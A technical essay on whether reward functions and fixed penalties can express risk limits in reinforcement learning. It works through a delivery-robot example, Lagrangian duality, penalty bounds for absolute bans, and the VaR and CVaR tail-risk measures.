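Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a lower one, with the largest possible gap between them. If that gap is zero, no reward works.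 In the valve example, the fringe consists of open–open and shut–shut, and the equation above forces the gap to be zero.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can reach an optimal policy from any other policy by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. The optimal policy must be acceptable. If it were not, the improving path to it from an acceptable policy would pass through the fringe, where the value is lower. A path from an unacceptable policy to the optimal one must then pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set, so the unacceptable policy's value is no higher than that of some fringe policy and lower than that of every acceptable policy.

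The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its input includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be very long. An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴, or 81, deterministic policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. The result also requires rewards that can take any numerical value. If the designer can use only rewards of 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for it.

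Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a randomly chosen transition function. They varied six features, including the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. The fraction of sets that a Markov reward could express was below one in nearly all cases. It was clearly higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they all had to be optimal. The fraction fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another, though Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may be specific to their environments.

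These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. They don't show how often a Markov reward can express a risk limit, because a risk limit sorts policies by their violation probability, while a random set of policies need not follow any common measure. If the state contains the memory needed to apply the rule, some Markov reward with a threshold always expresses the limit.

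A second experiment tested what an agent learns from a reward the algorithm constructed. It used a small grid with a flag, a fire and a 0.35 probability that the agent slips sideways at each move. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a direction in which no slip could carry it into the fire, and it relied on slips to make progress. With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, its final policies, averaged over 50 runs, fell slightly short of a perfect match with the acceptable ones. This gap shows that a standard reward for reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard can favour a policy outside the acceptable set.

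The algorithm needs a known environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Risk limits are even more sensitive to the environment, because changing the transition probabilities can also change which policies are acceptable.

### Ranking all policies

A designer who cannot select exactly the acceptable policies might still want a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The indicator reward does this if the ranking depends only on violation probability. Rankings that treat the limit as a dividing line are harder to express with a reward.

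Skalse and Abate study this in a general setting. An agent has k Markov rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, with expected totals J₁ to Jₖ, and a rule ranks all policies on the basis of these totals. Their Theorem 1 states that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ,

where the weights are fixed numbers. Rules that no weighted sum can reproduce are therefore out of reach of every Markov reward on the same states.

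The proof relies on the fact that each expected total is a linear function of the policy's visit counts. Two policies with the same J₁ to Jₖ must tie in the ranking, so the single reward must give them the same expected total J. Since J is linear and depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus at most a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about a group whose preferences follow a utility function. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

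They apply the theorem to two rules that involve limits. One sets a threshold for each reward and ranks policies by how many thresholds they reach. According to their Corollary 4, no Markov reward can reproduce this ranking if at least one threshold separates some policies from others. A count can only take whole values, whereas expected reward changes gradually as the agent shifts probability from one action to another. With the robot's limit as the only threshold, all mixtures with p up to 0.1 tie for first and the rest tie for last. The expected reward would have to be constant up to 0.1, drop suddenly and then be constant again. If every policy reaches the same thresholds, all policies tie and a constant reward expresses the ranking.

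Corollary 4 still applies when the limit equals the lowest attainable violation probability, even though a reward can then select the acceptable policies. If the robot must never enter the zone, the indicator reward correctly selects the slow route. But it ranks the mixture with p = 0.1 above the one with p = 0.5, while the counting rule ranks them equally. Few designers would object to the finer ranking, so this failure matters less than failing to select the acceptable policies.

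The other rule, which earlier put the mixture with p = 0.1 ahead of the slow route, ranks policies by J₂ if their J₁ reaches a floor c and places all others below them in order of J₁. For the robot, J₁ is minus the violation probability, c is −0.001 and J₂ is the expected delivery reward. As p increases from 0 to 0.1, the mixture rises in the ranking. Just above 0.1 it falls below the slow route, and it keeps falling until p = 1. No expected reward produces this ranking, whether the reward is Markov or depends on the whole run, because expected reward is linear in p and so cannot rise and then fall.

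Skalse and Abate's Corollary 5 states the result for Markov rewards in general and lists the exceptions. If R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way, either of them expresses the rule. If every policy reaches the floor, only R₂ matters, and if no policy reaches it, only R₁ does. They also count the case where the floor equals the highest attainable J₁, but this is an exception only if all the policies that reach the floor have the same J₂. Suppose the robot must never enter the zone and can choose between two slow routes that avoid it, with delivery rewards of 8 and 7. Among policies that sometimes take the fast route, the ranking depends only on how often they take it, not on which slow route they use otherwise. Because expected reward is linear, any single reward that matches this ranking must give both slow routes the same expected reward, but the rule ranks the route worth 8 above the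 route worth 7.

### Objectives that can include a threshold

Expected reward can equal the probability of a violation, but a chance constraint also compares that probability with a limit, after averaging over runs.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and determines, for each pair, whether one can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. One of them, the "inner" nonlinear reward, applies a function to each run's total reward before averaging. If the function may be arbitrary, this formalism is exactly as expressive as trajectory-level rewards. The "outer" version averages first and then applies the function, which could be 1 if the expected total is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It can express the goal of making a particular run occur with at least a given probability, with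 no preference for higher probabilities. No trajectory-level reward can do this, because if making the run more likely raises the expected reward, making it more likely still raises the expected reward further.

Sixteen of the formalisms fall into two groups:

| What the objective evaluates | Can it include a threshold on a probability? |
|---|---|
| Markov rewards, reward machines, long-run average reward or linear temporal logic | no |
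| The average of any score for whole runs, including functions of one or several run totals | no |
| A function of one expected total | yes |
| A function or ordering of several expected totals | yes |
| A function or ordering of visit counts, or of distributions over runs | yes |
| A function of the policy itself, or a directly stated ordering of policies | yes |

The remaining formalism, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term to the objective that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for instance to encourage randomness. It cannot express some rankings of policies that a function of one expected total can.

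Some of the positive answers hold only under certain conditions. A function of one expected Markov total can include a limit on the robot's violation probability only if the state contains the memory needed to evaluate the rule. The comparison also covers only stationary policies, for which visit counts determine the distribution over runs. Visit counts do not always determine that distribution for history-dependent policies, as the two road-crossing policies show, so an objective based on visit counts cannot express every probability limit for them. An objective based on distributions over runs still can. The negative answers also hold for history-dependent policies.

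The more expressive objectives are probably harder to optimise. The comparison concludes that no formalism is both "dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques". Its authors suspect, but do not prove, that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. One difficulty is that an objective with several expected totals may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state to express everything that a function of visit counts can. With four states and three actions, that is 48 rewards.

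Another difficulty is that the function applied to the expected total can be arbitrary. The paper suggests repeating the comparison with restrictions, such as allowing only continuous or differentiable functions. Both restrictions would rule out a strict risk limit, because its function jumps at the limit. The function is also flat everywhere else, so a small improvement to a policy that is far too risky leaves its score unchanged, and an algorithm that learns by small improvements gets no guidance. But a single threshold on one expected total is much simpler than the most general formalisms in the comparison, so their likely intractability is weak evidence about how hard it is to train an agent under one risk limit.

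## What a fixed penalty for violations can and cannot enforce

A designer may not need every acceptable policy to be optimal. For many purposes it is enough if the agent learns the best policy that the limit allows. The usual proposal is to keep the reward for the task and subtract a fixed penalty λ when the agent breaks the rule. Suppose the agent loses λ once per run, at the first violation. A policy π with expected task reward J(π) and violation probability V(π) then has an expected total of

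J(π) − λV(π).

This total is the expected value of a single reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. The designer only has to choose λ.

### The two routes under a penalty

The delivery robot's slow route never enters the zone, so it earns 8 whatever the penalty. The fast route earns 10 − 0.01λ, so the two routes earn the same when λ is 200. A mixture that takes the fast route with probability p earns 8 + (2 − 0.01λ)p.

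| Penalty λ | Slow route | Mixture, p = 0.1 | Fast route | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8.1 | 9 | fast route only |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 8 | every mixture |
| 300 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 | slow route only |

If the penalty is below 200, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. If it is above 200, the robot always takes the slow route. At exactly 200, all mixtures of the two routes are equally good. The best permitted policy is the mixture with p = 0.1, which has a task reward of 8.2, but no penalty makes it the only optimal policy.

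The break-even penalty is the fast route's extra reward divided by its extra risk, or 2/0.01 = 200. This calculation doesn't use the limit of 0.001, so a limit of 0.005 would lead to the same three outcomes.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, find the same pattern in an even smaller example. An agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0, or take an action that pays 1 and leads to failure. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk allows it to take the risky action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 gives the two actions the same value, and then any probability of taking the risky action, from 0 to 1, is optimal. They conclude that a penalty by itself is a poor tool for tasks where the norm permits some risk.

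### Why the best permitted policy does not stand out

The general theory of constrained optimisation seems at first to promise more. It uses a function called the Lagrangian, which for a limit ε is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(V(π) − ε).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The extra term λε does not depend on the policy, so the same policies maximise L and the penalised reward.

For the robot, the maximum of L over all policies is 10 − 0.009λ when λ is at most 200, and 8 + 0.001λ when λ is larger. This maximum is lowest at λ = 200, where it equals 8.2, the task reward of the best permitted policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that the lowest maximum equals the best permitted task reward for constrained decision processes in general, a property called strong duality. Let λ* be the multiplier at which the maximum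 is lowest. The best permitted policy π* complies with the limit, so L(π*, λ*) is at least J(π*). Since J(π*) equals the maximum of L at λ*, π* must maximise L(π, λ*).

Training an agent on the penalised reward, even with λ*, does not guarantee that it will learn the best permitted policy. Csaba Szepesvári, in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the contrary assumption the "scalarization fallacy". The best permitted policy maximises the Lagrangian, but other policies usually do too. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the best permitted policy has to randomise, as it does for the robot, some deterministic policy achieves the same expected penalised reward without solving the original problem.

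At least one of the tied policies must break the limit. The randomised optimum has the same expected task reward and violation probability as a mixture of deterministic policies, all of which tie under the penalised reward. One of these policies must have an expected task reward at least as high as the mixture's. If they all complied with the limit, that policy would be a deterministic optimum among the permitted policies, contrary to the assumption that every such optimum randomises.

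Szepesvári illustrates the problem with two states, Left and Right, and two rewards, r₀ and r₁. The agent must maximise the expected value of r₀ while keeping that of r₁ at or above zero. In Left, it can stay, which gives 0 for both rewards, or move to Right, which gives 1 for r₀ and −1 for r₁. In Right, it can only stay, which gives 1 for both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

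Suppose the agent starts in Left with probability 0.8 and in Right otherwise, and let m be the probability that it moves when it starts in Left. The expected value of r₁ is 0.2 − 0.8m, so m may be at most 0.25. The best permitted policy sets m to 0.25 and has an expected r₀ of 0.4. If the two rewards are combined into r₀ + λr₁, moving from Left yields 1 − λ and staying yields 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and the expected r₁ falls to −0.6. If λ is above 1, it never moves, and the expected r₀ is only 0.2. If λ equals 1, every value of m is optimal.

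In the example, the right behaviour in Left also depends on how often runs start there. If the agent always starts in Left, it must never move, but if it starts there in at most half of all runs, it can always move. No combined reward can reproduce this dependence, because in an ordinary decision process one policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

Szepesvári illustrates what is missing with rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each option with equal probability, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. But Bob can gain by changing his strategy unless she also plays each option equally often. In the robot's case, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimise the Lagrangian. If the robot takes the slow route, the opponent sets λ to 0 and the robot gets 8. If the robot uses the mixture with p = 0.5, which exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower the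 total indefinitely by raising λ. Only the mixture with p = 0.1 guarantees 8.2, because V(π) − ε is then zero and λ has no effect. With a fixed penalty, λ no longer depends on the policy, so this mixture has no advantage over the others.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two limits. An agent moves among three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and a third in region 2. Otherwise it should spend as much time as possible in region 0, where it cannot remain for two steps in a row. A policy that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends a third of its time in each region, which is the best permitted result. With fixed weights, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in region 0, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to region 0 every other step,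 which leaves too little time to meet both limits. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the higher reward, or in either one if their rewards are equal. If one equals 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the region with the lower reward. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward, so maximizing it does not determine which policy the agent follows.

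Even knowing λ* exactly therefore does not solve the problem. If the robot overestimates the fast route's reward by just 0.01, it will take that route every time. Some algorithms adjust λ as the agent learns instead of keeping it fixed.

The best permitted policy needs little randomness. Szepesvári cites a result from a textbook by Eitan Altman that, with n constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states. A robot with one risk limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

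### If the robot may not randomise

A designer might try to remove the difficulty by ruling out coin tosses and requiring the robot to choose one route and keep to it. Suppose the robot also has a middle route, with a task reward of 8.1 and a violation probability of 0.001. This route is exactly at the limit and is the best single route that the norm permits.

The robot will choose the middle route only if that route's penalised reward, 8.1 − 0.001λ, is at least as high as those of the other two. It is at least the slow route's 8 only if λ is at most 100. It is at least the fast route's 10 − 0.01λ only if 0.009λ is at least 1.9, so λ must be at least about 211. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the robot switches directly from the fast route to the slow one as λ rises past 200.

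The forbidden mixture of the slow and fast routes with p = 0.1 has the same violation probability as the middle route but a task reward of 8.2, so it earns 0.1 more at every penalty. Its total is a weighted average of the totals for the slow and fast routes, so at least one of those two routes must also beat the middle route. No fixed penalty can therefore select the middle route. Some other Markov reward does, but the designer can write that reward only by knowing in advance that the middle route is the right choice.

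A fixed penalty works well if the middle route is better than the mixtures. If the middle route's task reward is 8.5 instead of 8.1, it is the only optimal policy for every λ between about 167 and 500, even if the robot may randomise. If the middle route's violation probability were 0.0008, the best permitted policy would take the fast route about 2 per cent of the time and the middle route otherwise, earning about 8.53. A robot with a penalty of 300 would always take the middle route and earn 8.5, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. A fixed penalty can come close to the best permitted reward when the agent has many good policies with similar risks, provided that the designer can find the right λ.

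### Charging only for risk above the limit

A penalty of λ per violation applies to all risk, including the part that the norm allows. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an objective that charges only for the excess. Applied to a limit on violation probability, it is

J(π) − κ max(0, V(π) − ε),

where κ is a fixed factor. With κ = 300, the robot's total rises from 8 for the slow route to 8.2 for the mixture with p = 0.1, then falls to 7.3 for the fast route. The best permitted policy is now the only optimum. If the robot may not randomise, the same factor selects the middle route with the task reward of 8.1.

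According to the paper's theorem, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least the Lagrange multiplier. But for the robot, κ has to be strictly larger, because at κ = 200 every mixture with p of 0.1 or more earns 8.2.

This objective applies the limit after averaging over runs, so it is not an expected reward, and the designer cannot assign the penalty to individual runs. An algorithm has to estimate the policy's violation probability, compare it with the limit and penalize the difference.

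### How large a penalty guarantees the limit

A fixed penalty can still guarantee that the agent complies, if the designer accepts some unnecessary caution. Suppose some policy S never breaks the rule, and let J_max be the highest expected task reward of any policy. If π maximises the penalised reward, it does at least as well as S:

J(π) − λV(π) ≥ J(S).

Rearranging this, and using the fact that J(π) is at most J_max, gives

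V(π) ≤ (J_max − J(S)) / λ.

For the robot, J_max is 10 and the slow route has J(S) = 8, so the violation probability of any optimal policy is at most 2/λ. A penalty of 2,000 guarantees that it is at most 0.001. The designer can choose the penalty from an upper bound on the best task reward and a lower bound on the task reward of one safe policy, without knowing how likely the robot is to enter the zone on any route.

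With the two original routes, any penalty above 200 makes the robot comply. But no penalty below 2,000 is enough for every environment with the same two rewards. If the fast route had a violation probability of 0.00101, just above the limit, a robot with a penalty of 1,900 would still take that route, because 10 − 1.9 is more than 8.

If training is imperfect and the agent's policy falls short of the highest penalised reward by at most η, then V(π) is at most (J_max − J(S) + η)/λ. With η = 0.5, the robot's designer would need a penalty of 2,500. If every policy carries some risk, S can be the safest policy, and the bound becomes V(S) + (J_max − J(S))/λ. A large enough penalty can then guarantee any limit above the lowest attainable risk. The result also holds if the agent loses λ for every violation instead of once per run, because the expected number of violations is never smaller than the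 violation probability.

To get this guarantee, the designer gives up some reward that the norm permits. With a penalty of 2,000, the robot always takes the slow route and earns 8, although the norm would allow it 8.2. If it also had the middle route, which earns 8.5, it would still choose the slow route and give up 0.5. When the limit allows some risk, increasing λ does not in general make the solution of the penalised problem converge to that of the constrained one, although Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) write in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that it does. As λ increases, the robot keeps taking the slow route, which complies with the limit but is not the best policy within it.

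Large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.25. They compared penalties from 0 to 5 for entering the lava, and agents with larger penalties took longer to converge. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

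### Absolute bans

A fixed penalty can express an absolute ban exactly. Suppose the robot must never enter the zone, so the limit is 0. Suppose also that the problem has finitely many states and actions, every run is sure to end, and some policy obeys the ban. Then, for every large enough penalty λ, the optimal policies are exactly the best of those that never enter the zone.

To prove this, first include in the state whatever memory is needed to apply the rule, so that V(π) is an expected total of a Markov reward. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Let v be the smallest violation probability above zero among them, and let J₀ be the highest task reward of any policy that never breaks the rule. Choose

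λ > (J_max − J₀) / v.

A deterministic policy that ever breaks the rule has a penalised reward of at most J_max − λv, which is less than J₀, an upper bound on the reward of deterministic policies that never break it.

The result extends to policies that randomise or use more memory. In a finite problem, the visit counts of any policy are a weighted average of the visit counts of deterministic stationary policies, so its penalised reward is the same weighted average of theirs. None of their penalised rewards is above J₀, so the average equals J₀ only if every deterministic policy with positive weight obeys the ban and has a task reward of J₀. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it obeys the ban and has a task reward of J₀.

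For the robot, v is 0.01, so the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200, and every penalty above 200 correctly expresses "never enter the zone". Mixtures can have violation probabilities far below 0.01, but this gives them no advantage. A mixture that takes the fast route with probability p gains 2p in task reward and loses 0.01pλ in penalties. Both amounts are proportional to p, so when λ is above 200 the loss exceeds the gain for any p above zero.

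The proof can fail if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose the robot can choose any distance from the zone, and earns 8 + 2√x if it accepts a violation probability of 0.01x, with x between 0 and 1. The reward gained per unit of added risk grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no finite penalty reduces the violation probability to zero. With a penalty λ of at least 100, the best choice is x = (100/λ)², which gives a violation probability of 100/λ². A penalty of 2,000 reduces this to 0.000025.

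Massiani and colleagues nonetheless prove a version of the result for systems with infinitely many states, in which each action has a certain outcome. A controller then either fails or does not, so it cannot accept a tiny probability of failure. They call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. They assume that once the agent leaves this set, failure follows within T steps. For a system that moves in discrete steps, a penalty is sufficient if it exceeds

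[ A(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (B − C)/γ − W ] / γᵀ.

Here A is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, and B is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the kernel or is taken outside it. C is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside. Each state in the kernel has a best return that the agent can earn from it without failing, and W is the lowest of these returns. The bracketed terms account for what the agent could gain before it fails, compared with staying safe. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discount on a penalty that comes T steps later.

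This last factor can dominate. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and W = 0, a penalty of about 13 is enough if failure comes within 10 steps, and about 15,000 is enough if it can take 500. Any larger penalty also works. The result may explain why fixed penalties often succeed in robotics, where designers usually want to rule out failure altogether. Massiani and colleagues mention a benchmark in which penalty methods found useful controllers that met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly concludes that an agent that uses a model of its environment to anticipate danger can avoid violations if the penalty is large enough and the model is accurate.

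Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider environments where chance may make some failures unavoidable, and ask which penalty makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. Their answer is that the reward for ending in an unsafe state should be below both the lowest ordinary reward and

(R_min − R_max) D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability C measures the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. The formula has the same structure as the threshold in the proof above. The product (R_max − R_min)D limits how much reward is at stake, and C limits how small a difference in risk can be.

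They also state that with any milder penalty the optimal policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. This is too strong, because if the safest route also had the highest task reward, the robot would take it without any penalty. The formula is most useful as a sufficient condition. It does not apply if two policies are equally safe from every state, as when a robot has two different routes that both avoid the zone, because C is then zero.

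An exact ban is also impossible if the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and is often added to encourage exploration, because the optimal policy then takes every available action with positive probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can still make the optimal policy safe to within any chosen tolerance above zero. The bonus can also help enforce limits that allow some risk. If the robot's bonus is the entropy of its choice at the depot, calculated with natural logarithms, a penalty of about 420 makes the mixture with p = 0.1 the only optimum. But the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so this objective is no longer an expected reward. The designer also needs to know the rewards and risks of both routes to calculate the penalty.

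### A penalty tuned in one town

Suppose the designer tests several penalties in the robot's home town and settles on 300. The robot takes the slow route and complies with the norm. The company then sends the robot to a town where the slow route is the same but the fast route has a task reward of 12. The fast route's penalised reward is 12 − 3, or 9, which is more than the slow route's 8, so the robot always takes the fast route and enters the zone in one run out of a hundred. The norm is the same in both towns, but the break-even penalty has risen from 200 to 400.

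A safer road can have the same effect. If the home town halves the fast route's violation probability to 0.005 and the route's task reward stays at 10, the route's penalised reward rises from 7 to 8.5. The robot then switches to the fast route, and its violation probability rises from zero to 0.005, five times the limit. Because the road is safer, the designer would have to raise the penalty to keep the robot within the limit.

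A suitable λ thus depends on the available policies, their task rewards and their risks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right coefficients also depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. If the company switches from measuring rewards in euros to cents, the penalty also has to be a hundred times larger.

Tessler and colleagues tested fixed penalties on six simulated robots. The robots had to move forward while keeping the average torque of their motors below 25 per cent. Each robot learned with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and the results for 0 and 0.1 were:

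| Robot | Torque, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0 | Torque, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 32.8% | 16.5 |
| Walker | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 13.6% | 823.5 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,610.7 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 28.5% | 1,151.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 13.87% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ant met the limit and kept most of its reward. The half-cheetah also met the limit but lost all its reward, while the swimmer and humanoid exceeded the limit. Tessler and colleagues conclude that a coefficient that works in one domain may lead to "catastrophic failure" in another.

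The experiment supports their conclusion about transfer, but it does not rule out that some fixed penalty would have suited a given robot. A coefficient in the wide gap between 0.1 and 100, or slightly below 0.1, might have worked better. Some results also reflect imperfect learning. A higher penalty could never increase the torque used by an agent that always found the best policy, yet the humanoid used more torque with a coefficient of 100 than with none. The experiment limited an average rather than the probability of an event, but the same trade-off between reward and penalty applies to both.

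A penalty based on the general bound transfers better between towns. Suppose that in every town, some policy avoids the zone and has an expected reward within 4 of the highest possible before the penalty. A penalty of 4,000 then keeps the violation probability of every optimal policy within 0.001. But the robot would refuse a route with a violation probability of 0.0005, half of what the norm allows, unless the route's expected reward before the penalty was at least 2 higher than the safe route's.

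## Tail-risk limits such as value at risk and expected shortfall

A fixed penalty is the same for every violation, but a robot that clips a kerb does much less damage than one that hits a pedestrian. Where damage varies this much, a designer may prefer to limit the damage in the worst runs. The usual measures for this are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. A threshold on one expected reward can express any VaR limit but not, in general, a CVaR limit.

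### Value at risk as a chance constraint

Let C be the total cost of a run, and let β be the fraction of runs that count as the worst, such as 0.01. The VaR is the lowest cost level that a run exceeds with probability at most β:

VaR(C) = min { z : Pr(C > z) ≤ β }

Many authors name the measure after the confidence level 1 − β, so their "99 per cent VaR" is the VaR for β = 0.01.

The limit VaR(C) ≤ d is equivalent to the chance constraint Pr(C > d) ≤ β. The VaR is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most β. If the chance constraint holds, d is such a level, so the VaR is at most d. Conversely, if the VaR is at most d, C exceeds d no more often than it exceeds the VaR, so the chance constraint holds. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, therefore use the two terms interchangeably. They consider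 VaR particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle.

With an indicator reward of −1 for every run that costs more than d, a policy meets the VaR limit exactly when its expected reward is at least −β. To give this reward during the run, the designer includes the running cost in the state and gives −1 when it first exceeds d. If later negative costs could bring the total back to d or below, the designer has to wait until the end of the run to give the reward. With whole-number costs and d = 50, the state needs 52 values for the running cost, one for each number from 0 to 50 and one for all totals above 50.

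The two road-crossing policies show why the running cost matters. Suppose each crossing on red costs 1. The policy that tosses one coin for both crossings costs 2 in half of all runs, and the policy that tosses a new coin at each crossing costs 2 in a quarter of them. Both have an expected cost of 1, but for β = 0.3 the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1. The first policy is safer under the rule "never cross on red", but the second is safer under a budget of one crossing on red per run.

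A VaR limit does not restrict costs beyond the chosen level. If a policy costs 100 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise, its VaR for β = 0.01 is 0, and it would still be 0 if the rare cost were a million. VaR can also make diversification appear to increase risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the VaR of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.008. Each has a VaR of 0 for β = 0.01, but the probability that at least one loses 100 is about 0.016, so the two together have a VaR of 100.

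### The average cost of the worst runs

Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. They assume for simplicity that no single cost has a positive probability. The costs of a robot's runs often violate this assumption, and then the definition can give misleading results. For the policy that costs 100 in one run out of 1,000, the average of all costs at or above the VaR of 0 is only 0.1, and the average of the costs above it is 100. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, a tenth cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is 10.

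Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, use a definition that gives 10. They average the VaR over all tail fractions u between 0 and β:

CVaR(C) = (1/β) ∫₀^β VaRᵤ(C) du

In the example, VaRᵤ is 100 for u below 0.001 and 0 for larger u. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* develops the theory of CVaR for distributions with jumps and finds that CVaR is still "coherent". This technical standard for risk measures requires, among other things, that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks. The two loans each have a CVaR of 80, and their combined CVaR is about 101, below the sum of 160.

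The two measures can favour different policies. In an example by Bäuerle and Ott, one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the other always costs 0.5. For β = 0.5, the first action has the lower VaR (0 compared with 0.5) but the higher CVaR (2 compared with 0.5).

### Why banking regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, long used VaR with β = 0.01 for banks that calculate their trading risks with their own models. In a 2012 consultation paper, it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, mainly because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the chosen level and so does not capture tail risk. Expected shortfall reflects both the size and the likelihood of those losses. The committee adopted the change in its 2016 standard for market risk and set β to 0.025.

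If losses follow a normal distribution, the change makes almost no difference. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that both measures then equal the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 2.33 for VaR with β = 0.01 and 2.34 for expected shortfall with β = 0.025. The two measures diverge when large losses are rare. For example, a position that loses 100 with probability 0.009 and nothing otherwise has a VaR of 0 and an expected shortfall of 36 at these levels.

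However, expected shortfall (CVaR) is harder to estimate than value at risk (VaR). In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) simulated a choice between two actions with fat-tailed rewards, where extreme values are relatively common. The second action's rewards were those of the first plus a fixed amount, so it was better by either measure. The decision maker had 1,000 sample rewards for each action and chose the one with the better estimated VaR or CVaR for β = 0.1. When the tails were fattest, choices based on VaR were right markedly more often than those based on CVaR.

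The likely reason is that a few extreme samples can dominate an average but hardly affect a percentile. The problem grows as β shrinks. With 1,000 runs and β = 0.01, a CVaR estimate depends on only ten runs. The 2016 standard kept VaR for checking banks' models, by counting the days when losses exceed VaR. This count estimates the expected value of an indicator, so it does not depend on how far losses exceed VaR.

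### Two acceptable policies with an unacceptable mixture

Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove a formula for CVaR that doesn't require the VaR to be known first:

CVaR(C) = min over s of { s + E[(C − s)⁺] / β }

Here (C − s)⁺ is the part of the cost C above s, or 0 if C is below s. Raising s slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by Pr(C > s)/β times that amount, so the total falls while Pr(C > s) is greater than β and stops falling once s reaches the VaR. For the policy that costs 100 in one run out of 1,000, the minimum is at s = 0, where the formula gives 0 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.

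For any fixed s, the expression in braces for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each policy, as with expected reward. But the best s for the mixture may not be the best for either policy alone, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs and can be higher than both.

Let policy A always cost 10, and let policy B cost 100 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. For β = 0.01, each has a CVaR of 10. An even mixture costs 100 with probability 0.0005, 10 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Its worst 1 per cent of runs consists of all the runs that cost 100 and enough of those that cost 10 to fill the remaining 0.0095. The average is

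(0.0005 × 100 + 0.0095 × 10) / 0.01 = 14.5.

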